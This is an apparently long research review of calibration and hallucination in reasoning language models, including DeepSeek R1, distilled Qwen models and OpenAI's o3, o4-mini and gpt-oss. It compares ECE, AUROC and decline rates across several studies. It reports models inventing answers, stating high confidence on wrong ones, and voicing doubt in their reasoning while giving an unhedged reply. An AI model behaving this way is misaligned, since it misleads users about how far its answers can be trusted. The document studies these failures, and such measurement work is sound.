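Despite R1's lower ECE, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than V3's did. On SimpleQA, the AUROC was 0.695 for V3 and 0.705 for R1. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 0.615 before distillation and 0.611 after. Training to reason made almost no difference within either pair, and both DeepSeek models scored higher than both Qwen models.

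The training mainly shifted the general level of confidence, down for R1 and up for the distilled model. Subtracting 20 points from every confidence V3 stated would do much the same as R1's training. It would bring V3's ECE to about 0.32, R1's level, provided every bin stayed overconfident, and V3's AUROC would not change. A user who sees only the stated confidence is still better off with R1's, but R1's reasoning helps very little in deciding which answers to check first.

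The AUROC figures cover different questions for each model, because R1 attempted some that V3 declined. This weakens the comparison, since adding questions a model has almost no chance of answering correctly can raise or lower its AUROC.

### Asking for the confidence afterwards

R1's advantage also depends on when it states its confidence. These are the SimpleQA results for all three prompts:

| Model | Percentage | Probability | Self-reflection |
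|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.515 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.551 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.623 | 0.614 | 0.506 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.702 | 0.700 | 0.725 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview | 0.624 | 0.617 | 0.656 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.625 | 0.664 | 0.515 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.719 | 0.709 | 0.738 |
| DeepCoder-14B | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.734 |

Asking for a probability instead of a percentage made little difference. With self-reflection, where the model gives its confidence in a second turn, R1's ECE rose to 0.551 and it did worse than V3. Assuming R1's accuracy stayed at about 30%, its average stated confidence was now about 85%, up from 62%.

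All five reasoning models did worse on SimpleQA with self-reflection, and all three instruction-tuned models did better. R1 may have done worse because it expresses doubts in its reasoning. A confidence stated immediately afterwards would reflect those doubts, but the solution shown to it in the second turn may leave them out. The study did not test this explanation. The instruction-tuned models may have improved simply because they declined to answer more of the hardest questions, since the first turn no longer asked for a "best guess".

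On FreshQA, self-reflection lowered the ECE of every model except R1. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the false premises in FreshQA's questions may explain the contrast with rare facts. Self-reflection gives a model another chance to notice that a question makes no sense, but it doesn't add to what the model knows about an obscure painter.

### Size, base model and training

Further reinforcement learning seems to undo some of the damage distillation does to calibration. Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview had an ECE of 0.624 on SimpleQA, against 0.702 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The two were about equally accurate on the shared questions, so the improvement came almost entirely from lower confidence. But 0.624 only matches Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had no long-reasoning training. At 14 billion parameters, the same step lowered the ECE by just 0.014.

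Zeng and colleagues describe a "U-shaped" pattern: calibration on facts gets worse with fine-tuning on reasoning text, then partly recovers with reinforcement learning. The results from their small models support this only moderately, because most of the recovery comes from Skywork. They also cite R1 as evidence for the effect of reinforcement learning, but that comparison isolates the effect much less well.

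R1 has about 20 times as many parameters as the larger distilled Qwen model and was built on a different base model with different pretraining text. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers first trained R1 on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning, fine-tuned it on a mixture of reasoning and other text, and applied reinforcement learning again. The distilled models received only the fine-tuning on that mixture.

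The training text alone therefore can't explain why the distilled models' stated confidence is so high, since R1 learned from it too. A small model may learn from the text to answer firmly about facts that only DeepSeek's large model had learned. Or R1's last round of reinforcement learning may have lowered its confidence. Testing R1 from before that round would help decide between these explanations, as would testing a Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek trained such a model, with 32 billion parameters, but the study does not include it.

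Other work suggests that the training method affects accuracy on facts, which is a separate matter from stated confidence. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) tested a wide range of reasoning models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Models trained with only fine-tuning or only reinforcement learning did worse than the non-reasoning models they came from, while those trained with both did not. DeepCoder-14B doesn't fit this pattern well, because it had both and still got fewer of the shared questions right than Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

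Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared R1 with an 8-billion-parameter distilled model on expert-level exam questions in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. Another language model rated how decisive the wording of each reasoning step sounded. R1 got more answers right but sounded less decisive, which agrees with the stated percentages on SimpleQA.

The same study also compared two small instruction-tuned models with versions of the same base models fine-tuned on reasoning text from R1. The fine-tuned versions wrote far more hesitantly. On SuperGPQA, the decisiveness score fell from 0.80 to 0.46 for a Llama model and from 0.96 to 0.58 for a Qwen model. Yet Gani and colleagues found that confidence measured from token probabilities and the models' internal activity stayed high. Small models evidently pick up R1's hesitant style easily, so a distilled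 model's "wait, let me check" is not a reliable sign of lower internal confidence.

Newer small reasoning models are still overconfident on factual questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.178 for Qwen3-14B on one group of factual questions and 0.542 on another, before any correction. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity at the point where its reasoning ends and its answer begins, and the classifier's estimates were far better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. At least in this model, much of the information needed for a more accurate confidence estimate was present when the reasoning ended, but the stated confidence did not reflect it.

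The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Kumaran that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will answer or decline far better than it predicts whether the answer is right, even for reasoning models. This may connect the refusals with the overconfidence, since a model that has stopped declining could be expected to state high confidence on almost every question. The distilled models did so on SimpleQA, although a month later Yoon and colleagues found R1-Distill-Qwen-32B better calibrated than its instruction-tuned counterpart on easier questions.

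## April and May 2025: invented answers from compact reasoning models

Zeng and colleagues measured the confidence that small reasoning models state on rare facts. Other evidence from the same spring concerns how often such models answer wrongly when they could have declined. A wrong answer is not necessarily overconfident, since the model may also say it is only 10% sure. But most chatbot replies don't state a confidence level, so a reader can't tell an invented birthplace from a remembered one.

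### OpenAI's questions about people

OpenAI released the reasoning model o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April 2025. Their system card, a document on the models' safety tests, compares them with the older o1 on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people (OpenAI, 2025). The card gives each model's accuracy and its "hallucination rate", the share of questions it answered wrongly. Subtracting both from 100% gives the approximate share it declined to answer.

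| Question set | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 52% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 20% |

On PersonQA, o4-mini gave three times as many wrong answers as o1. OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. That accounts for only part of the difference. Of o4-mini's 32 extra wrong answers per 100 questions, 11 correspond to its lower accuracy and 21 to its lower rate of declining to answer.

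Because o3 gave more right answers than o1, lack of knowledge can't explain its result. OpenAI attributed the result to o3 making more claims overall, and so more true and more false ones. Per 100 questions, o3 declined 29 fewer than o1 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. OpenAI did not know why o3 behaved this way and called for more research.

PersonQA is an internal test, and Willison (2025) found no further published details of it, so outsiders can't tell how obscure the people in it are. The comparison also includes only models with reasoning training, so it can't show that such training caused the wrong answers. The card describes o4-mini as trained with reinforcement learning but doesn't specify whether OpenAI also distilled it from a larger model.

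### Two sizes with similar training

A cleaner comparison of sizes came in August 2025, when OpenAI released two reasoning models that anyone can download. They have about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained both to reason with methods similar to those it used for o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they are almost equally good at competition mathematics, with 92.5% and 91.7% on the 2025 AIME at the highest reasoning setting. On facts they are far apart:

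| Model | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Declined | PersonQA: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% |
| o4-mini | 23.4% | 75.0% | 1.6% | 35.6% | 36.1% | 28.3% |

The smaller model attempted nearly every SimpleQA question and got more than nine in ten of them wrong. On PersonQA it answered about half as many questions correctly as the larger model but declined to answer more often, so its share of wrong answers was only four percentage points higher. Size seems to limit what a model can recall, while how often it guesses varies with the kind of question.

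In the o4-mini row, the share of wrong answers on PersonQA is 36%, down from 48% in April, while accuracy is still about 36%, so a hallucination rate can evidently fall without a gain in accuracy. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, though it warned in its April card that figures for models already in use come from their latest versions.

DeepSeek's 2026 models support OpenAI's point about size and knowledge. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports *SimpleQA Verified* scores for two earlier models before any training to reason: 30.1% for the smaller V4-Flash and 55.2% for the larger V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports a large gap between the finished models on knowledge questions, and attributes it to how much each size retains from pretraining.

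### A small model that declines

Later the same week, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported results for a compact reasoning model that behaved quite differently. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, so it declined about half. Its predecessor, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The full-size gpt-5-thinking answered far more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini (55%), but also more wrongly (40%).

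The mini model chose well which questions to decline. If it knew as much as o4-mini and had declined half the questions at random, it would have answered about 12 of every 100 questions correctly, but it answered 22 correctly. So compact reasoning models don't have to invent answers, and this one had usable information about what it didn't know. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 models to hallucinate less, including when they rely on their own knowledge.

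The card also compares reasoning models with a non-reasoning model, GPT-4o, which the April card did not do, and the result depends on the task. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o was wrong on 52% of the questions and o3 on 46%. On biographies written without web access, o3 and o4-mini did much worse than GPT-4o. OpenAI's chart shows that about 24% of o3's factual claims and 38% of o4-mini's were false, compared with 6% of GPT-4o's. The figure for gpt-5-thinking-mini was about 4%. OpenAI used o3 with a web browser to check each claim.

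The evidence from 2026 is more limited. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three model sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna. A newsletter post by ndurner, *GPT 5.6 release*, reports that the flagship Sol hallucinates less than GPT-5.5 and that the two cheaper models hallucinate more, but it gives no figures. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 showed the same pattern OpenAI had seen in o3. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the model declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

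### Accuracy by type of training

OpenAI's results for o3 seemed to contradict DeepSeek's report that R1 did better on SimpleQA after it was trained to reason. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues attributed the difference to the training method. They sorted reasoning models into three groups and compared each model with a non-reasoning counterpart on all of SimpleQA and 17,944 questions from TriviaQA. The table gives the counterpart's accuracy, then the reasoning model's.

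| Training | Reasoning model | Counterpart | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on reasoning text, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8% → 28.5% | 76.8% → 79.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B | the same model with reasoning off | 5.8% → 6.7% | 61.1% → 65.1% |
| | GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | 3.5% → 4.5% | 48.2% → 50.6% |
| | GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base | 8.4% → 9.0% | 68.1% → 70.8% |
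| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 4.9% → 1.8% | 45.4% → 15.5% |
| | DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3% → 5.9% | 54.5% → 34.4% |
| | DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7% → 5.9% | 64.1% → 58.5% |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning text only (distillation) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% → 5.2% | 64.3% → 58.6% |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7% → 7.4% | 64.1% → 63.0% |
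| | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2% → 3.9% | 63.2% → 47.2% |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9% → 16.9% | 74.1% → 75.2% |
| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8% → 5.2% | 60.6% → 62.3% |

All four models with both kinds of training improved on both sets. Four of the five distilled models got worse on SimpleQA, and R1-Distill-Llama-8B lost nearly half its right answers there. Li and Ng (2025) also found in a separate study, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, that reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning makes hallucinations significantly more common. The causes they name include noisy training updates and a tendency for training to settle on a poor solution that small changes can't improve.

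The contrast between the groups is less certain than it looks. Apart from R1's, the improvements on SimpleQA are one point or less, and with this many questions, chance can easily produce differences of half a point. The two groups were also compared with different kinds of models. The distilled models were compared with versions described as base models, meaning trained only on raw text, which saw three worked examples in the prompt. Three of the four models in the first group were compared with chatbots or, in one case, with the same model with its reasoning turned off. Ordinary chatbot training might make a model lose some of the same facts. Zeng and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with the chatbot version of Qwen2.5-32B and found them equally accurate on the questions both attempted.

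These figures also don't separate wrong answers from missing ones. Yao and colleagues treat lower accuracy as more hallucination, but a model that outputs "I don't know" or never finishes its reply loses accuracy without inventing anything. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's accuracy on ordinary trivia fell so steeply, from 45.4% to 15.5%, that missing answers may well account for part of the drop.

The researchers checked whether heavy retraining makes a model forget facts by measuring how far its parameters had moved. GLM-4-Z1-32B's accuracy rose even though its parameters had moved over three times as far as R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's. This counts against the simplest version of the idea, but an average over all parameters doesn't show whether the ones that matter for a given fact have changed.

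### Flaw repetition

To find out how the reasoning goes wrong, the researchers used another model, Qwen3-32B, to look for two patterns in the wrong answers. In flaw repetition, a model proposes something false, seems to reconsider it, and then repeats it in slightly different words. It tries no other candidate, so nothing in the text can correct the error, and the repeated wording probably makes further repetition more likely. In the worst case, the model reaches its length limit before it answers.

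Their example is a question about what Daemon Targaryen says to Rhaenyra about living in fear in an episode of *House of the Dragon*. DeepMath-Zero made up a line beginning "Life is a game of fear", then kept repeating it, introducing it with "says to Rhaenyra" and then "tells Rhaenyra", and never gave a valid answer. Long reasoning of this kind is very different from weighing real alternatives, which Yoon and colleagues link to more accurate stated confidence.

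### Think-answer mismatch

In a think-answer mismatch, the reasoning settles on one answer and the reply gives another. For example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was asked which musician founded the Red Hot Peppers. Its reasoning suggested Freddie Keppard without complete certainty, raised the possibility that it was someone else, and settled on Keppard while still expressing doubt. Its reply named Fred Hager without hedging and described the Red Hot Peppers as a studio group on the OKeh label.

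The paper marks this answer wrong because its answer key lists Keppard. The key is also wrong, because the Red Hot Peppers were Jelly Roll Morton's band and recorded for Victor. The example is still useful because the model expressed doubt twice in its reasoning but not in its reply, so a user who saw only the reply would have had no warning. R1's stated confidence may have left out its earlier doubts in a similar way when Zeng and colleagues showed the model its finished solution and then asked how confident it was.

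Neither pattern is common enough to explain most of the wrong answers:

| Training | Model | Flaw repetition: SimpleQA | TriviaQA | Mismatch: SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 5.6% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 17.8% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Distillation only | R1-Distill-Qwen | 9.7% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

(The paper's text gives the distilled model's size as 32 billion parameters and its table as 7 billion.)

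At least 89% of the distilled model's wrong answers on SimpleQA showed neither pattern. Mismatches were no more frequent in that model than in GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both kinds of training. So a distilled model typically reasons its way to a wrong answer without getting stuck and reports the answer it reached, which is consistent with it not knowing the fact.

### Agreement among ten answers

Yao and colleagues also tested calibration, measuring confidence by the agreement among ten answers to each TriviaQA question rather than by asking the model how sure it was. The last column below shows estimated average agreement, calculated by adding ECE to the TriviaQA accuracies above. This assumes that agreement exceeded accuracy in every bin.

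| Reasoning model | ECE of counterpart | ECE of reasoning model | Implied average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 0.146 | 0.120 | 83% → 83% |
| DeepMath-Zero | 0.114 | 0.156 | 66% → 50% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.112 | 0.127 | 76% → 71% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.110 | 0.183 | 72% → 81% |

The researchers conclude that distillation alone and reinforcement learning alone both damage calibration, while combining them improves it. The estimates suggest more mixed effects. GLM-4-Z1-32B's ECE fell by about as much as its accuracy rose, while the agreement among its answers did not change. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's answers agreed with each other less often than its counterpart's did, and its ECE rose only because its accuracy fell by more than its agreement.

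Qwen3-14B is the one clear case of growing overconfidence. Its answers became about nine points more consistent but less than two points more accurate. Even this result needs some caution, because consistency depends on how much randomness is allowed in picking each word, and the researchers used different settings for different model families.

### Why a model can agree with itself and be wrong

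Ten replies from a model to the same question aren't ten independent pieces of evidence, because they all come from the same parameters. The randomness only affects which of the model's probable answers comes out. Suppose a model has never learned where a minor Algerian painter was born. The name suggests Algeria, and Algiers is by far the Algerian city that appears most often in its training data, so the model gives "Algiers" a 90% probability. On average, nine replies in ten will be "Algiers", even if the painter was born in Oran.

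Reasoning doesn't necessarily help, because each new chain of thought starts from the same clue. If every chain infers Algiers from the painter's name, the chains add no evidence about the painter, and agreement among the answers may even rise. Agreement is informative when a model that lacks a fact spreads its guesses over many candidates, but not when one wrong candidate stands out.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) documents cases in which this also happens with facts a model has learned. The model gives a wrong answer with high probability, and its sampled answers have low semantic entropy, which means they differ little in meaning.

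The model in the example could still write "Algiers, 30%" in all ten replies, so the ten-sample test can't establish whether distilled models overstate their confidence. The direct evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues, who found that distilled models do this on rare facts.

### The hidden-state probes

Finally, the researchers looked for signs of uncertainty inside the models. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes at each token. They trained the probe on the hidden state at the last token of each TriviaQA question, before the model had written anything, to predict whether the answer would be right. They held back 20% of the questions for testing.

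They report that the probes did worse on models with only one kind of training and better on models with both. For example, probe performance fell from 63.2% to 47.2% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which had only one kind. They conclude from this that incomplete training destroys some of a model's internal information about its own uncertainty.

The published numbers can't support that conclusion. Nine of the ten probe accuracies match the models' own TriviaQA accuracies to the decimal. The probe for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero reportedly scored 15.5%, but it makes a yes-or-no prediction, so reversing its output would give 84.5% accuracy. Either the model accuracies ended up in the wrong table, or the probes learned to predict "right" for every question. The classifier that *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports for Qwen3-14B also suggests that at least one distilled model keeps such information.

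## May 2025: evidence that slow thinking improves stated confidence

Zeng and colleagues had found that the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was more overconfident on rare facts than the ordinary chatbot built on the same base model. A month later, Yoon and colleagues tested the same two models on more familiar questions and found the reasoning model less overconfident. In their paper, which appeared at NeurIPS later that year, they attribute the improvement to slow thinking, in which the model considers alternatives and backtracks. The results are good evidence that reasoning lowers a model's confidence on ordinary trivia to a more realistic level, but weaker evidence that it helps the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

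### The models and the task

The study compares six reasoning versions of four models, Qwen2.5, Qwen3, GLM-4 and LG's EXAONE-3.5, with ordinary versions of the same models. All have about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, ask for facts. The other four are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions.

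The researchers prompted every model to reason its way to an answer, assess how far it could trust that reasoning, and choose one of ten confidence classes. They scored each class by its midpoint, so "almost certain" counted as 95%, the highest confidence a model could state.

### Lower confidence at similar accuracy

The table gives the results on factual questions for four of the reasoning models. Each cell shows the ordinary model's result first and the reasoning model's second.

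| Models | Question set | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | TriviaQA | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.176 → 0.157 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| | NonambigQA | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.303 → 0.241 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview | TriviaQA | 71.8% → 73.8% | 0.129 → 0.052 | 0.176 → 0.150 | 0.769 → 0.795 |
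| | NonambigQA | 51.7% → 47.0% | 0.297 → 0.219 | 0.303 → 0.247 | 0.720 → 0.759 |
| GLM-4-32B → GLM-4-Z1-32B | TriviaQA | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.137 → 0.120 | 0.675 → 0.777 |
| | NonambigQA | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.269 → 0.251 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5-32B → EXAONE-Deep-32B | TriviaQA | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.178 → 0.175 | 0.749 → 0.763 |
| | NonambigQA | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.302 → 0.289 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

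Unlike GPT-3.5 on school arithmetic, these reasoning models did not lower their ECE mainly by getting more answers right, since their accuracy was similar to that of their counterparts. On NonambigQA, all four were less accurate than their counterparts, which would have raised their ECE if their confidence had stayed the same.

Accuracy plus ECE again gives a rough estimate of mean confidence. On NonambigQA, mean confidence was about 81% for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 69% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. If the distilled model had been as confident as the Instruct model, its ECE would have been about 0.32 instead of 0.195. For the GLM pair, accuracy fell by 7 points and mean confidence by almost 11.

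The ordinary Qwen model placed more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the top two confidence classes. The distilled model used more of the scale, and its confidence closely matched its accuracy when that confidence was above 60%.

These differences are too large to be due to the choice of questions. Yoon and colleagues tested this pair of models on five new samples of 1,000 questions from each set. On TriviaQA, average ECE was 0.100 for the ordinary model and 0.051 for the distilled one, with standard deviations of about 0.015. This gap is smaller than in the main test but still clear. On NonambigQA, the averages were 0.306 and 0.223.

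The evidence on ranking is weaker. In the same samples, the distilled model's AUROC was higher by less than 0.02 on both sets, and on TriviaQA the standard deviation was about as large as the difference. In the main test, the models always chose the most probable next token. With the random sampling usually recommended for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, its AUROC was 0.767 on TriviaQA and 0.716 on NonambigQA, slightly below the ordinary model's 0.769 and 0.720, but its ECE was still much lower than the ordinary model's.

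The researchers attribute the lower AUROC to the distilled model using many confidence values while the ordinary model used mostly two. This explanation is doubtful because breaking ties at random leaves AUROC unchanged on average, so extra values lower the score only if they tend to put wrong answers above right ones. The GLM models provide better evidence of improved ranking, since their AUROC rose by 0.10 on TriviaQA and 0.08 on NonambigQA.

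### The count of 33 out of 36

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on six question sets, and report that the reasoning model was strictly better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. In the other three, the ordinary model had the higher AUROC. This happened with GLM-4 on both mathematical sets and with EXAONE-3.5 on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA.

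The researchers attribute these exceptions to the multiple-choice format. Ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and 85% when they had to choose the closest one. The options gave them a hint about their own errors that an open question would not have given.

The paper's full results contain a fourth exception. On the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.105, worse than the ordinary Qwen model's 0.094. The reasoning models did better in 32 comparisons, counting all three calibration scores.

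The May 2025 version of the paper also appears to contain a mistake. It gives QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B in thinking mode the same accuracy and calibration scores, to three decimals, on all six sets. Two different models are very unlikely to produce identical results, so one row is probably a copy of the other. Without these two models, the count is 20 out of 24, including all eight comparisons on factual questions.

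Qwen3-32B can run with its reasoning on or off. In an additional test, the researchers asked it for a phrase such as "Highly likely" instead of a number. Turning reasoning on lowered its ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA, and raised AUROC by more than 0.10 on both. Accuracy rose by only 2.5 points on TriviaQA and less than one on NonambigQA. Both modes use the same parameters, so differences in knowledge or training can't explain this result.

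The other models gained less from this form of question. EXAONE-Deep had a slightly higher ECE than its counterpart on NonambigQA, and so did GLM-4-Z1-32B on TriviaQA. Asking for a number directly also removed most of the reasoning models' advantage in ECE.

On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, which requires expert knowledge as well as reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.245, compared with 0.431 for the ordinary model. The distilled model also answered more questions correctly (40.1% against 33.3%), and this higher accuracy accounts for part of the improvement. Its confidence was more realistic overall, but its AUROC was only 0.537, up from 0.522 for the ordinary model, so a user could hardly have used its confidence to decide which answers to check.

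### The added confidence assessment

Three of the reasoning models, R1-Distill, Skywork-OR1 and GLM-4-Z1, rarely followed the instruction to assess their own confidence. The researchers read 100 pieces of reasoning by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and found such an assessment in only four. They therefore let each of the three models finish its reasoning, removed the marker that ends it, and inserted a sentence beginning "Okay, now let's assess my overall thinking process". The model then continued its reasoning.

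This gave those models a second round of text that their counterparts did not get. As a control, the researchers gave the ordinary models two turns, one to answer and another to assess and state their confidence. The researchers also tried two prompts from earlier work, one that asked for four candidate answers with a confidence for each, and another that asked for four steps of reasoning with a confidence after each. The table shows the ECE for each prompt, with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as the Qwen reasoning model.

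| Model family | Question set | One turn | Two turns | Four candidates | Four steps | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | TriviaQA | 0.129 | 0.135 | 0.141 | 0.107 | 0.042 |
| | NonambigQA | 0.297 | 0.309 | 0.327 | 0.278 | 0.195 |
| GLM-4 | TriviaQA | 0.084 | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.105 | 0.029 |
| | NonambigQA | 0.246 | 0.338 | 0.319 | 0.228 | 0.209 |
| EXAONE | TriviaQA | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.104 |
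| | NonambigQA | 0.302 | 0.326 | 0.372 | 0.269 | 0.288 |

Adding a second turn made calibration worse in five of the six cases. Asking for four candidates made it worse in all six, although Tian and colleagues had found in 2023 that the same technique lowered ChatGPT's calibration error. Asking for four steps with a confidence after each improved calibration in five cases. With this prompt, EXAONE-3.5 had a lower ECE on NonambigQA than the reasoning model EXAONE-Deep, which is an exception to Yoon and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models remained consistently better. Their conclusion holds for the Qwen and GLM models.

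The two-turn control isn't an exact match, because the ordinary models assessed their answers after giving them, while the reasoning models did so while still thinking. A more direct check is to leave out the added assessment. Without it, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B had an ECE of 0.063 on TriviaQA and 0.187 on NonambigQA, still far below the ordinary model's 0.129 and 0.297. But its AUROC fell to 0.763 and 0.718, just below the ordinary model's. Most of its advantage in ECE therefore came from its own reasoning, while its small advantage in ranking depended on the added assessment.

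### The council of 500

To see how confidence changes during reasoning, the researchers interrupted R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at every token and had it state an answer and its confidence. In their example, they asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. The model correctly answered Cleisthenes every time, so only its confidence changed.

The model first listed Solon, Cleisthenes and Pericles. It wrote that Solon had introduced a council of 400 and ruled him out. It then listed what Cleisthenes had done, and its confidence rose when it added that he had also created the council of 500. Confidence fell when the model turned to Pericles and rose again when it wrote that it didn't think Pericles had established the council. Confidence was highest near the end, when the model wrote that it was pretty confident and wasn't mixing up any details.

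Ruling out Solon and Pericles is a good reason for more confidence in Cleisthenes, but confidence also rose when the model wrote "I'm pretty confident," which adds no evidence about Athens. A single example can't establish that these changes make confidence more accurate, because a model could become more confident in a wrong answer in the same way.

The researchers therefore repeated the test on whole question sets. They divided each piece of reasoning into tenths by length and collected an answer and a confidence at each step from 0% to 100%. They used only the factual questions, where stopping early has little effect on accuracy. They then fitted a straight line to each calibration score.

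Calibration improved steadily in the reasoning models. With each additional tenth of the reasoning, ECE on TriviaQA fell by about 0.007 for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and about 0.016 for both GLM-4-Z1-32B and EXAONE-Deep. Over the full reasoning text, ECE for the latter two fell by about 0.16 and AUROC rose by about 0.26. The non-reasoning models mostly showed no significant trend. On NonambigQA, the non-reasoning models that the researchers plotted had their best Brier scores before any reasoning and worse scores at the end.

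The significance tests probably overstate how certain the trends are, because the eleven points on each line aren't independent. They come from the same questions, and each piece of text contains all the earlier ones. But the contrast between the two kinds of model appeared in several model families, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

### Removing parts of the reasoning

The next experiment tested which parts of the reasoning matter. The researchers edited R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning, gave it back to the model, and had it state an answer and a confidence again. They made three kinds of change:

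- They cut the added confidence assessment.
- GPT-4.1 removed or reworded hedges such as "I think" and "maybe", keeping the rest as it was.
- GPT-4.1 cut the alternatives and the backtracking, leaving only what supported the final answer.

In the original reasoning about the Order of the Elephant, the model considers other countries and returns to Denmark, but writes that it is not 100% sure. The rewrite without hedges still goes through the other countries but states flatly that the order is Danish. The rewrite without alternatives keeps only a few sentences about Denmark and its royal family. The researchers checked 100 examples of each type of rewrite. Their criteria were met by 91 of the rewrites without hedges and all of those without alternatives.

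In this table, implied confidence is again accuracy plus ECE.

| Reasoning | TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | Implied confidence | NonambigQA: ECE | AUROC | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 77% | 0.195 | 0.749 | 69% |
| No confidence assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 79% | 0.187 | 0.718 | 68% |
| No hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 84% | 0.262 | 0.784 | 76% |
| No alternatives | 0.161 | 0.734 | 89% | 0.341 | 0.728 | 84% |
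| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 85% | 0.359 | 0.618 | 82% |

Accuracy differed by about one point at most between the four versions with reasoning, so the differences in ECE come almost entirely from differences in confidence. With no reasoning, the distilled model's implied confidence was 85% on TriviaQA and 82% on NonambigQA, nearly the same as the ordinary Qwen model's 85% and 81%. On these questions, distillation alone did not lower the model's confidence, which fell only once the model had written out its reasoning.

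The model was slightly more confident when it reasoned without considering alternative answers than when it didn't reason. A few sentences that all support one answer apparently work like an argument for it, with nothing that might lower the model's confidence.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that alternatives and backtracking matter most for calibration, but their figures suggest that hedges matter about as much for ECE. When they instructed GPT-4.1 to remove alternatives, they also told it to remove every expression of uncertainty, so the last rewrite removes both. On TriviaQA, removing hedges raises ECE from 0.063 to 0.109, and removing alternatives as well raises it to 0.161, so each step adds about 0.05. On NonambigQA, each step adds just under 0.08.

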